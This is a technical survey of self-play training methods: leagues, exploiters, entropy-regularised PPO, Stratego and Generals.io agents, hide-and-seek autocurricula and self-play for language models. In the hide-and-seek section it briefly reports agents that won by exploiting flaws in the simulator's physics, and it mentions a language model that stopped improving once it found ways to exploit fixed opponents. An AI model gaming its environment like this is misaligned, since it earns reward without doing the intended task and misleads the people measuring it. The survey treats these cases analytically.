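The main drawback of a league is that most of the agents it trains are not the one the trainer wants to keep. Zhang and colleagues note that AlphaStar's three agent types greatly increased the computation needed for training. The table compares the three leagues, but their games differ too much for the totals to show which method is most efficient.

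| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents learning at once** | 12 | 9 | 1 |
| **Main agents' share of training hardware** | 25% | 33% | 100% |
| **Hardware** | 384 TPUs (Google's AI chips) | 144 GPUs | 1 GPU |
| **Training time** | 44 days | 57 days | 27 hours |

The drone figure doesn't include the work of training the 20 fixed policies. A trainer who already has a varied set of policies can start with a fixed pool like this for little extra work, but the pool never adapts to the learner. Exploiters are worth adding when the learner beats the entire pool but still loses to simple attacks.

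Reset rules should depend on how quickly an exploiter can catch up. The trainer can record whether exploiters join the league because they reached the required win rate or because time ran out. If most run out of time, they need more computing power, a longer training period or a stronger starting point. Giving one exploiter several times the usual training budget helps show whether the main agent is robust or the other exploiters had too little time.

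The opposite problem arises when exploiters keep succeeding with the same attack. Han and colleagues tried having each new exploiter continue from the most successful earlier one. When the training periods were too short, the league filled up with strong exploiters that played alike, and the main agent's estimates of its chances changed abruptly. Continuing from a moderately successful exploiter was more stable. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) suggests starting exploiters from different policies. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives each exploiter a specific goal and reports that its exploiters are much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) aims to reduce the data that exploiters need.

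An agent trained in a league can still be unprepared for strategies that no league member uses. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026), Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues trained an ordinary agent with a self-play league in MicroRTS, a small strategy game. Against the two strongest opponents they had kept out of training, it won 55% and 1% of its games. With the same league and number of training steps, they also trained a system that scouts the opponent and chooses among high-level commands during the game. It won 97% and 34% against the same two opponents, so the ordinary agent's losses were not due only to a lack of suitable training opponents.

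## Whether an opponent pool is needed

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes most training programs for large games as two nested loops. The inner loop improves one policy against the opponents it receives, and the outer loop selects those opponents. Checkpoint sampling, PSRO and leagues all use an elaborate outer loop, while plain self-play has almost none. Several recent results suggest that a well-tuned inner loop can produce most of a policy's strength without an elaborate outer loop.

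### The case for pools

Theory gives good reasons to distrust plain self-play in games with hidden information. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2026) sets out these reasons before challenging the usual conclusion. Some algorithms estimate a value for each action and always pick the highest, so they cannot randomize and can end up maximally exploitable. Policy-gradient methods can randomize because they adjust the action probabilities directly, but without a regularization penalty they still tend to cycle or diverge. In contrast, fictitious play and double oracle have convergence proofs.

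The methods those proofs cover take a lot of computation, because every round requires training a new best response. Counterfactual regret minimisation usually needs fewer rounds, but its neural versions either learn from very noisy feedback or collect their data with random play, which seldom reaches the positions that matter.

### The policy-gradient hypothesis

The proofs that learners cycle concern updates without a penalty on the policy itself. Magnetic mirror descent has such a penalty, and Rudolph and colleagues point out that ordinary policy-gradient methods share its three ingredients: a pull towards higher scores, a penalty that keeps the policy random and a limit on the size of each update. PPO, the most widely used, maximises the average over sampled actions of

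$$\min\left[\,r A,\; \mathrm{clip}(r, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\,\right] + \alpha H.$$

Here $r$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and $A$ is its advantage, or how much better it scores than the policy's average in that situation. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising a good action's probability by more than 20% does not improve the objective further, which limits the size of the update. $H$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly training rewards that randomness.

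The policy-gradient hypothesis is that policy-gradient methods, properly tuned, do at least as well as deep learning versions of fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimisation in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that PPO, a policy-gradient method, looked weak in earlier papers because researchers expected it to fail and so tuned it less carefully. These games also seem to need a larger entropy bonus than single-agent tasks, so the usual settings would have been too low.

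Researchers agree that a self-play learner can cycle through strategies indefinitely without a penalty on its current policy. They disagree only about whether such a penalty prevents cycling as well as a pool of old opponents would.

### Seven algorithms in five games

Testing this requires games large enough to need a neural network but small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly. Leduc poker has only 936 situations that a player can tell apart, so an agent meets each one repeatedly. Rudolph and colleagues wrote fast exploitability calculations for five games with between 6 and 27 million such situations. One is Liar's Dice, in which each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice and the players make rising claims about all four dice. The other four are 3×3 Hex and tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, each played under two different rules. When a player tries to take an occupied cell,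 they choose again under the classical rule and lose their turn under the "abrupt" rule.

They compared three policy-gradient methods (PPO, its variant PPG and magnetic mirror descent) with R-NaD, Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP), PSRO and ESCHER, a neural form of counterfactual regret minimisation. For each game and algorithm, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds each. This took 7,000 runs (5,250 in the first stage and 1,750 in the second), each lasting 10 million steps.

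The three policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability and performed about equally. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was never competitive, and PSRO was competitive only occasionally, in Dark Hex. The methods ranked similarly in matches between their trained policies. The table shows PPO's average score, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Game | Distinguishable situations | Against NFSP | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
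|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

PSRO occasionally succeeds in Dark Hex, plausibly because the first player can win that game every time. An equilibrium therefore needs no bluffing, and PSRO can find one with a single deterministic best response. In the other four games, the first player has only a partial advantage.

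Samuel Sokota, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026) that nobody had noticed this earlier because the field had not done the engineering needed to evaluate its algorithms rigorously.

Rudolph and colleagues say they have not established the hypothesis. Four of the five games are similar. They tested only the original NFSP and PSRO, although dozens of variants exist, and all the algorithms still seemed to be improving after 10 million steps. The fixed budget probably hurts PSRO most. If each response took 100,000 games, as in the Leduc poker experiments with Anytime PSRO, and each game lasted about ten moves, 10 million steps would be enough for only about ten responses.

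The search for good settings also started from each program's defaults, except that the policy-gradient methods used the entropy bonus from the magnetic mirror descent paper, which had already used it on two of these five games. This gave them a head start, though trying 50 random variations per algorithm should have reduced it. A more important doubt for a trainer is that NFSP differs from PPO in its learning algorithm as well as its opponents, because it learns best responses by Q-learning. None of the seven entries was PPO with a share of its games played against old checkpoints, which is how OpenAI Five was trained. The benchmark is therefore good evidence against these particular pool methods at this budget, but little evidence about the effect of adding a modest pool to a learner that already works.

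### Noise in the learning signal

Some of the exploitability left after plain self-play has nothing to do with the choice of opponents. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of it to the way PPO estimates advantages. The standard method, generalised advantage estimation, adds up the surprises that follow an action:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

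Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $V(s)$ is a network's estimate of the expected score from state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to later steps.

In matching pennies at equilibrium, with $\lambda = 1$, suppose the matcher shows heads. The opponent, who cannot see the coin, shows heads or tails at random. The matcher's two actions are equally good, so the true advantage of heads is 0. But the estimated advantage is +1 after a match and −1 after a mismatch, even if $V$ is perfect. This noise mostly fades in a single-agent task as the policy settles on the best actions, but it never does in a game that requires bluffing, because the players must keep acting at random.

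Fan and Farina's remedy uses a network that estimates $Q(s, a)$, the expected score after a specific action, and that sees both players' hidden information during training:

$$\hat{A}_t = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t) + \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k \left[r_{t+k} + V(s_{t+k+1}) - Q(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})\right].$$

$V$ is now the average of $Q$ over the policy's action probabilities. In matching pennies, a perfect $Q$ makes every term in the brackets zero, and the estimate is exactly 0 in every game. If $Q$ is imperfect, the estimate contains the errors in $Q$ instead of the noise.

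Fan and Farina call PPO with this change Variance-Reduced Policy Optimization, or VRPO. In Liar's Dice and the two abrupt games, it was over 15% less exploitable than every policy-gradient method they compared it with, with about 5% more computation. VRPO also beat PerfectDou, previously the strongest program for the three-player Chinese card game Dou Dizhu. In no-limit Texas Hold'em, it won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand against Slumbot over a million hands, a positive but indecisive result. Fan and Farina did not include a pool method in the exploitability test, but their result raises the possibility that an exploitable self-play agent needs a better learning signal more than it needs new opponents.

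### Ataraxos

Stratego, the game that DeepNash played, is a much harder test. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained their program Ataraxos starting from random play, with no human games and no opponent pool. One network arranges the pieces and another chooses the moves, and both learn together from games that the current networks play against themselves.

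The central idea is to start with a strong penalty and large updates, and to shrink both as play improves. For the move network, the penalty pulls towards choosing a movable piece at random and then a random move for it. The penalty's weight at iteration $t$ is $0.05/t^{0.3}$. The learning rate is $0.5/t^{1.1}$, kept between $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$. Over a run of about 42,000 iterations, these formulas give the following values.

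| Iteration | Learning rate | Penalty weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0063 |
| 10,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0032 |
| 42,000 | 0.000005 | 0.0021 |

This loosely follows the theory of magnetic mirror descent, in which a weaker penalty requires smaller steps. However, the learning rate stays at its maximum for the first 2,300 iterations while the penalty falls tenfold. Sokota and colleagues compare the policy's randomness to a reserve of energy. When they reduced the penalty too fast, the agent improved quickly at first, then lost its capacity to learn and often became easy to exploit. When they reduced it too slowly, its play stayed underdeveloped.

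Training took a week on 16 H100 processors. A third network, which predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, took another four days on four of them. The total cost was under $8,000, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million. DeepNash did not use a league either, so the saving is not an argument against pools.

In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, had time to prepare between games and earned $100 for each win. These conditions make the match a better test of robustness than the anonymous online games that DeepNash and AlphaStar played, although 20 games is a small sample.

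That score reflects search as well as self-play training. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out 1,000 short continuations and adjusts its policy for that position. This search added 123 Elo points to the move network, enough for an expected score of about 67% against the network alone. In the smaller Barrage Stratego, the networks played without search and won a 50-game series against each of three of the world's four top-ranked players. The series against Niemeijer was close, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws.

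The best evidence that Ataraxos did not cycle comes from matches between its checkpoints. Sokota and colleagues compared 22 checkpoints, spaced 2,000 iterations apart, playing at least 2,000 games between each pair. Later checkpoints generally beat earlier ones, so there was little sign of the forgetting that opponent pools are meant to prevent. However, old checkpoints are a limited set of opponents, and none was trained specifically to beat the final policy.

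### The Generals.io agent

Generals.io is a real-time strategy game on a grid, where each player gathers an army, sees only the cells near their own territory and wins by capturing the opponent's general. Straka and colleagues trained an agent for it with PPO and an entropy bonus. The agent played only against its current policy and received only a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, even though self-play games last about 730 turns. Early in training, an agent almost never captures a distant general, so they started with the two generals a few steps apart and moved them further apart in five stages.

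After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent played on the public ladder for two months. It finished first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. Its records against the two strongest human players were 189–67 and 32–18. The 32–18 record is much weaker evidence that the agent is the better player, since the 95% lower bound on its win rate against that player is only 51%.

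An earlier learned program, zero v3, had imitated expert games, received extra rewards for intermediate progress and trained in a population of three models. The new agent beat it 22–1, with the one loss caused by a connection failure. The match was not a controlled test of populations, because the new agent also had a different network and a much faster simulator, and it trained only on the quarter of its moves with the largest estimated advantages, positive or negative. In a separate test, this filter alone added 150 to 250 Elo points after 24 hours.

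### Averaging the parameters

Neither Ataraxos nor the Generals.io agent plays with the last network that training produced. Both use an exponential moving average of the parameters,

$$\bar\theta_t = 0.999\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + 0.001\,\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ are the parameters after iteration $t$. The average has no influence on training. About 63% of its weight falls on the last 1,000 iterations and the rest on older ones.

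Straka and colleagues played the average against the latest network at regular intervals in three large runs. The average was weaker at first because it still contained a good deal of the untrained network. From iteration 4,000 on, it led at every checkpoint, by a mean of 65 Elo points, or about 59% of games won. By iteration 39,000, the lead had shrunk to 32 points, or 55%. In Ataraxos, averaging gave similar or better results with less variation between random seeds.

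Straka and colleagues suggest two reasons. The average smooths out abrupt changes from single updates, and it may keep behaviour that worked against opponents the current policy no longer faces. They did not test the two separately. If the second reason is right, the average is a kind of substitute for a pool, storing information about recent policies in one set of parameters instead of many checkpoints.

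The $xy$ game shows when that could work. Suppose a learner circles the equilibrium at a constant distance and moves through an angle of $\omega$ radians per iteration. The moving average then circles too, but at a distance smaller by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (\omega/0.001)^2}}.$$

Averaging can hide a cycle only if the cycle is fast. If a lap takes 628 iterations, the average stays a tenth as far from the equilibrium as the learner. If a lap takes 6,283 iterations, it stays 71% as far, and if laps are ten times longer than that, averaging makes almost no difference. The effect is less predictable in a real network, because averaging two networks' parameters does not average their behaviour, although networks from nearby iterations are probably similar enough for it to work roughly.

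### Strong play and worst-case play

The large successes show that plain self-play with a suitable penalty can beat the best human players in two large games with hidden information, but not that its agents are hard to exploit. A ladder rating averages over the opponents an agent happens to meet, while exploitability depends on the one opponent that does best against it. In AlphaStar's experiments, the agent trained by plain self-play was rated almost as high as the one trained against the best mixture of opponents, yet it lost to some of its own past versions. Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitability exactly, but only in games small enough to allow it.

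A fair comparison would train one agent by plain self-play, one by self-play with past checkpoints and one in a league with exploiters, all with the same network, reward and total computation. It would then train new opponents against each agent. No one has done this at the scale of Stratego or Generals.io. AlphaStar's test of its exploiters comes closest, but its ratings may have favoured the larger leagues, and DeepMind did not compare the exploiters with the carefully scheduled penalties that Ataraxos later used.

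For a two-player zero-sum game, it is sensible to start with the current policy as the only opponent. The first things to tune are the entropy bonus or penalty, the learning rate and how quickly each falls. Averaging the parameters and saving checkpoints add little overhead, and the trainer should save checkpoints even without plans to train against them. If the newest policy clearly loses to an older one over 400 games or more, a stronger penalty or a slower schedule is the easiest change to try. If the losses continue, the policy can play a small share of its training games against past checkpoints, as OpenAI Five did.

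Exploiters are worth the much greater compute they require when an opponent trained against the finished agent wins with an attack that no checkpoint used, because replaying old versions cannot teach a defence against it. PSRO makes most sense where best responses take little compute to train and the trainer wants a mixture with a measured exploitability. A varied pool is the safer choice from the start in games with more than two players, or where an unfamiliar opponent can cause a crash, as in drone racing, because nearly all the evidence for doing without a pool comes from two-player zero-sum games.

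## Competition as a source of new tasks

Opponents also determine what a policy has to learn, because when one agent changes how it plays, the other faces a different problem. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, call the resulting sequence of problems an autocurriculum. They illustrate it with a player who places black stones alone on a Go board and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once the player has found it, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, whose white stones get in the way, turns the task into Go.

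Leibo and colleagues define a challenge as a change in how well one policy does relative to others. For example, if an opponent in a strategy game starts to attack early, building defences becomes more valuable to the learner, even though the learner's own policy hasn't changed. Ordinary reward-seeking then pushes the learner towards building them, without any bonus for exploring. The learner also has to work out how to build defences from basic actions such as moving and turning, so a change in the opponent's strategy can force it to acquire a new skill.

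The sequence can also repeat, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the same three tasks keep coming back. Skill accumulates only if the learner can still handle earlier challenges after it has met later ones. It can drop old habits without harm as long as old opponents don't start winning again. AlphaGo Zero, for example, rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that human experts play, then dropped some of them for new variations.

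### Hide-and-seek

In the best-known example, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 time steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 40% of it, so the hiders have time to prepare.

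After that, each hider gets +1 at every step when all the hiders are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Agents get a penalty for straying too far outside the play area, but no reward for touching a box or a ramp. Both teams learned by self-play with PPO, and their play went through six phases.

| Phase | Games played so far | What changed |
|---|---|---|
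| 1 | from the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 2 | 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls |
| 3 | 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| 4 | 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| 5 | 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| 6 | 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

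Each phase after the first is a response to the one before. The hiders, for example, had no reason to lock ramps until the seekers learned to climb them. The sequence also needed a lot of data per update. OpenAI reports that runs with the two smallest batch sizes never reached the fourth phase in the games allowed. Larger batches shortened the training time but did not greatly change the number of games needed.

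The researchers had expected the fourth phase to be the last. The fifth is possible only because the simulator lets agents push themselves along when they aren't standing on the ground, so an agent on top of a box can grab it and move with it. Other tricks relied on flaws in the simulated physics. The technology site Packt Hub lists hiders that forced the ramps out of the play area and seekers that ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and shot upwards. Because two of the six phases concern a quirk of the simulator, the study is weaker evidence of realistic tool use than the number of phases suggests, but it is still good evidence that competing agents find whatever strategies an environment allows.

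For comparison, OpenAI also trained agents that were rewarded for reaching situations they had rarely seen. These agents moved objects around with no apparent purpose and built nothing like a shelter.

To test whether the hide-and-seek agents had learned skills they could use elsewhere, Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks and compared them with agents that had learned by seeking novelty and with agents that started from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did modestly better on three tasks: locking boxes in a given order, locking a box and returning to the start, and moving boxes to marked positions. They had no clear advantage in counting objects or, more surprisingly, in building a shelter around an object. OpenAI's explanation is that the network's skills are entangled, so an agent that can position boxes precisely in the game needs much more training before it can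 use that ability in a new task.

### Simulated wrestlers

Bodies with many joints are a smaller test case, because even standing up is a skill agents have to learn. Besides sumo, Bansal and colleagues trained agents to race past each other to opposite goals, to block a runner, and to take or save penalty kicks. The winner normally gets 1,000 points and the loser −1,000. In sumo, both sides get −1,000 for a draw, so the game isn't strictly zero-sum and stalling until a draw is no better than losing.

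An untrained humanoid almost never wins by chance, so the agents also received points for basics such as standing and moving forward. These points faded to zero over roughly the first 10–15% of training. The agents went on to learn much more than these basics. Blockers raised an arm, and runners learned to duck under it. One sumo wrestler charged, and its opponent stepped aside at the edge of the ring. Penalty takers made quick feints to the left and right before kicking. Agents that received the points for basics throughout training lost to agents whose points had faded out. The losing agents just stood up and moved to the centre in sumo, and as kickers they carried the ball towards the goal, which was easy to defend against.

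Bansal and colleagues also tested a humanoid trained for sumo alone in simulated wind, which it had never encountered. Under the weakest gusts it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of 500, compared with 179 for a humanoid trained only to walk. Under the strongest gusts, the sumo humanoid averaged 123 steps and the walker 95. Sumo training already involves staying upright while being pushed, so the wind test was not very different from it.

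Kickers that always trained with the ball in one place could score only from there, and kickers that trained with widely varying ball and player positions from the start never learned to kick. Starting with a little variation and slowly adding more solved both problems. Agents also needed varied opponents, since those that trained for a long time against one opponent did poorly against opponents from other runs. Training three policies together and drawing opponents from all of them produced a clearly stronger humanoid but made little difference for the four-legged ant.

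*CompetEvo* (2024) let the shape of the body change during training along with the policy, whereas Bansal and colleagues had kept the bodies fixed. Racers developed larger front legs and used their momentum to throw themselves forward, and other agents became strong enough to flip their opponents over. These agents had a clear advantage over agents with the original body, but some of that advantage must come from stronger limbs rather than skill.

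### Changing the world as well as the opponent

An agent trained on a single game can reach a point where it has nothing more to learn from it. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Open-Ended Learning Team, Stooke and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by generating the games too. In its environment, XLand, a task combines a 3D world, a goal for each player and a set of other players. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, and a player earns one point for every time step in which its goal is met. XLand has more than $10^{16}$ possible layouts for a world of 9 by 9 tiles and more than $10^{37}$ two-player games.

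Most of these tasks are useless to an agent at any given moment, and training on a fixed mix of them did not work well, so XLand keeps changing the mix in response to the agent's results. Population-based training adjusts the rules for choosing tasks. Each new generation of agents starts by imitating the previous generation and can play against its policies.

Average scores mean little here because some tasks offer far more points than others. The researchers divide each score by the best that any mixture of their trained agents can achieve, then rank each agent's results from its worst to its median. One agent counts as better than another only if it does at least as well at every point in that range and better at one or more. An agent that masters 40% of the tasks and fails the rest therefore gets no credit for the tasks it masters.

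The final agent scored on every test task that a human could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag that it had never trained on. This is a low bar, because an agent scores if it meets the goal for just one step out of 900. More convincingly, about 30 minutes of further training on a new task often raised its score greatly, while agents starting from scratch often learned nothing.

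XLand picks tasks using hand-written rules. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) uses regret, the gap between the best possible score on a task and the learner's own. (Regret in the earlier convergence proofs compared a player with its best single policy over a whole run.) Regret is zero on an impossible level, where no better score can be achieved, and on a level the learner has mastered. An example in the paper shows why a trainer should choose the level and the opponent together.

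| Learner's regret | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent A** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| **Opponent B** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| **Opponent C** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| **Average** | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

Level 3 has the highest average regret of any level, and opponent C has the highest of any opponent, but the learner's regret against C on level 3 is only 0.4. Its worst weakness is against opponent A on level 1, where regret is 0.6. Neither average reveals this weakness, because a level can be hard against one opponent and easy against others. An open arena, for instance, may be hard only against an opponent that attacks head-on.

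MAESTRO looks for such pairs as follows.

1. It saves frozen copies of the learner as opponents and gives each one its own list of high-regret levels.
2. Before a game, it picks an opponent, favouring the one whose list contains the highest regret. Every opponent keeps a minimum chance of selection.
3. It then either takes a level from that opponent's list and trains the learner on it, or generates a random level, estimates the regret there and adds the level to the list if the regret is high enough. The learner doesn't train on the games that only test a new level.

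The opponents have to be frozen because a regret estimate goes out of date as soon as the opponent changes. The estimate is also approximate, since nobody knows the best possible score.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO on 13 laser-tag levels and 21 Formula 1 car-racing tracks, all designed by people. MAESTRO agents did best overall against agents from six other methods, each of which chose levels and opponents separately. None of these agents had trained on the test levels. MAESTRO agents also beat specialists that had trained only on the test level for the same number of updates, though MAESTRO used more play in total because it plays extra games to find its levels. In laser tag, MAESTRO favoured larger mazes at first. As the opponents improved, it switched to small, crowded ones, where the players meet sooner.

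### Digital Red Queen

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which two or more programs share one memory and try to make each other crash. The programs can overwrite each other's code and their own. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes and modifies such programs. Each round, the system searches for a program that does well in a battle with all the winners of earlier rounds, then adds it to the opponents for later rounds. The search groups candidates by how many processes they launch and how much memory they touch, and keeps the best of each group so that one early success doesn't replace all the others. The language model is not trained during this process, unlike models that train on problems they set themselves.

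A single round produced specialists. Kumar and colleagues evolved one program against each of 294 human-written ones. Of the human-written programs, 96% lost to or tied with at least one evolved program, but the average evolved program beat or tied only 28% of them.

The programs became more general with more rounds. Averaged over 96 runs, the latest winner beat or tied a growing share of 317 unseen human-written programs. One of the best programs beat 80% of human-written programs and tied another 4%. Part of the rise may come from longer search, because each round started from the earlier winners and so built on all the previous search.

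Generality rose even when each program only had to beat its immediate predecessor, but when programs faced the full history of ten rounds, there were 77% fewer three-way cycles among the winners. However, the tenth opponent changes the task much less than the second did, so the pressure to find something new fades as the history grows.

Winners from separate runs also came to behave more alike, though their source code stayed just as varied. Kumar and colleagues describe the effect as weak and visible only across many runs. This convergence suggests that Core War rewards one broad style of play, which is good for robustness but a poor sign for endless novelty.

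### What keeps the sequence going

Competition keeps producing useful tasks only if the losing side can learn to counter the winner. When Bansal and colleagues trained simulated ants to race only against the latest version of their opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Sampling older versions of the opponent fixed this. If one side wins almost every game, the trainer should bring back weaker opponents or change the environment in the loser's favour.

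The two sides don't need identical tasks, however. In XLand, a game's balance score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the players' goals can be made to match by swapping colours. A version of Capture the Flag scores 1 and hide-and-seek only ⅓, yet hide-and-seek produced six phases of strategy. The score doesn't account for the layout of the world, which can favour one player even when the goals match.

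For competition to keep producing new tasks, the game must also have strategies left to discover. In hide-and-seek, fewer phases appeared when Baker and colleagues made the worlds less random. It is hard to tell when no new strategies remain. The fourth phase lasted 270 million games, more than twice as long as the first three combined, and anyone who stopped training then would have concluded that the hiders had won.

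Repetition is easier to detect because it shows up in matches between checkpoints. The usual remedy is to add more old opponents to the training mix.

Watching games is the best way to catch tricks that exploit the simulator, because a win that uses one earns the same reward as any other win. Running the same frozen agents again after fixing the flaw shows how much of their success depended on it.

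### Checking that a new skill is real

A rising score can mean that one side improved or that the other got worse. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* that choosing the highest score on one side may only identify the weakest opponent on the other. Suppose hiders used to win half their games and now win 80%. If the new hiders still win only half their games against the old seekers, the seekers have probably got worse.

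Anne and colleagues compare training methods with a tournament in which each method's agents also play opponents trained by other methods. Matching agents from separate runs of one method can likewise reveal which have only adapted to their own training partners. Agents can also be tested in worlds that neither side trained on.

None of these matches shows whether the agent has learned a new skill or improved an old one. To test that, OpenAI recommends separate tasks that each target one ability, such as remembering where an object was. The agent's results need to be compared with those of an agent that starts from scratch and one with a different kind of earlier training, both given the same amount of practice on the new task. Without these comparisons, the three successes in the hide-and-seek transfer tests would have looked far more impressive than they were.

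## Self-play with language models

Researchers use "self-play" for three ways of training a language model. The model can play both sides of a game, set problems for itself to solve, or write answers that compete with its own earlier ones. Playing both sides of a game is closest to the methods described so far. When a model sets its own problems, neither side has to lose, and much of the theory of zero-sum games no longer applies.

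### Playing text games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. One model plays both sides, and the prompt tells it which side it is on. At each turn it reads the state of the game, writes out its reasoning and gives a move. At the end of the game, the winning side receives 1 and the losing side −1, or both receive 0 for a draw. Training makes the model more likely to produce the reasoning and moves that led to a win, and less likely to produce those that led to a loss.

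This signal is misleading if one seat has an advantage, as the first player does in tic-tac-toe. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average $b$ of the results $R$ for each seat in each game, and trains on the difference:

$$b \leftarrow \alpha b + (1 - \alpha) R, \qquad A = R - b.$$

Liu and colleagues subtract the average score for a player's seat from the result of each game, a method they call role-conditioned advantage estimation. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, a first player who wins 60% of games and loses 20% averages 0.4, so a win from that seat counts as 0.6. The second seat averages −0.4, so a win there counts as 1.4. Without this adjustment, the model stopped reasoning within 100 to 200 training steps. Its text shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

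The researchers wanted to improve reasoning outside the games. After 400 steps of self-play, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. As a control, they trained the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, which raised its score to 39.7, more than half of the gain from self-play.

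Kuhn poker alone raised the score to 43.4. A game with three cards can't teach much mathematics, so the training probably brought out abilities the model already had. Before training, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash less often than a player making random moves did, at both tic-tac-toe (17.5% versus 24.5%) and Kuhn poker (21.5% versus 31.3%). Many of those losses may have come from badly formatted or illegal moves. Models with more prior training also gained much less. The score rose by 2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 1.4 for a model already trained on reasoning problems.

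Liu and colleagues also trained the model against fixed opponents. It collapsed when the opponent moved at random. Against a fixed Mistral or Gemini model, it improved at first but stopped once it had found ways to exploit its opponent. The self-play learner always won 50–52% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of a continuing challenge, but a learner that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against its earlier version. The reasoning scores are better evidence that self-play helped.

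### Setting problems and solving them

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and the system runs the program to get the output. The solver then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program give a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. Before accepting a task, the system checks that the program runs, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same output twice.

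The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If it succeeds on a fraction $s$ of its attempts, the proposer earns

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This formula gives harder tasks a higher reward if at least one attempt succeeds, but a very hard task usually earns nothing because every attempt fails. If the solver's chance of success is $p$ and it makes $n$ attempts, the proposer's expected reward is $1 - p - (1-p)^n$. This is highest at a success rate of about 26% with eight attempts and about 6% with 64, so increasing the number of attempts favours harder tasks.

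A coding model with seven billion parameters improved from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests and from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Gains rose with model size, from 5.7 points at three billion parameters to 13.2 at fourteen billion.

Zhao and colleagues contrast Absolute Zero's 15-point gain in mathematics with an average gain of 0.65 points for six models trained on human coding problems. This comparison favours Absolute Zero too much, because four of the six started from an instruction-tuned version that was already good at mathematics. The other two started from the same coding model as Absolute Zero and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still clearly less than Absolute Zero did. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, Absolute Zero gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human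 mathematics problems.

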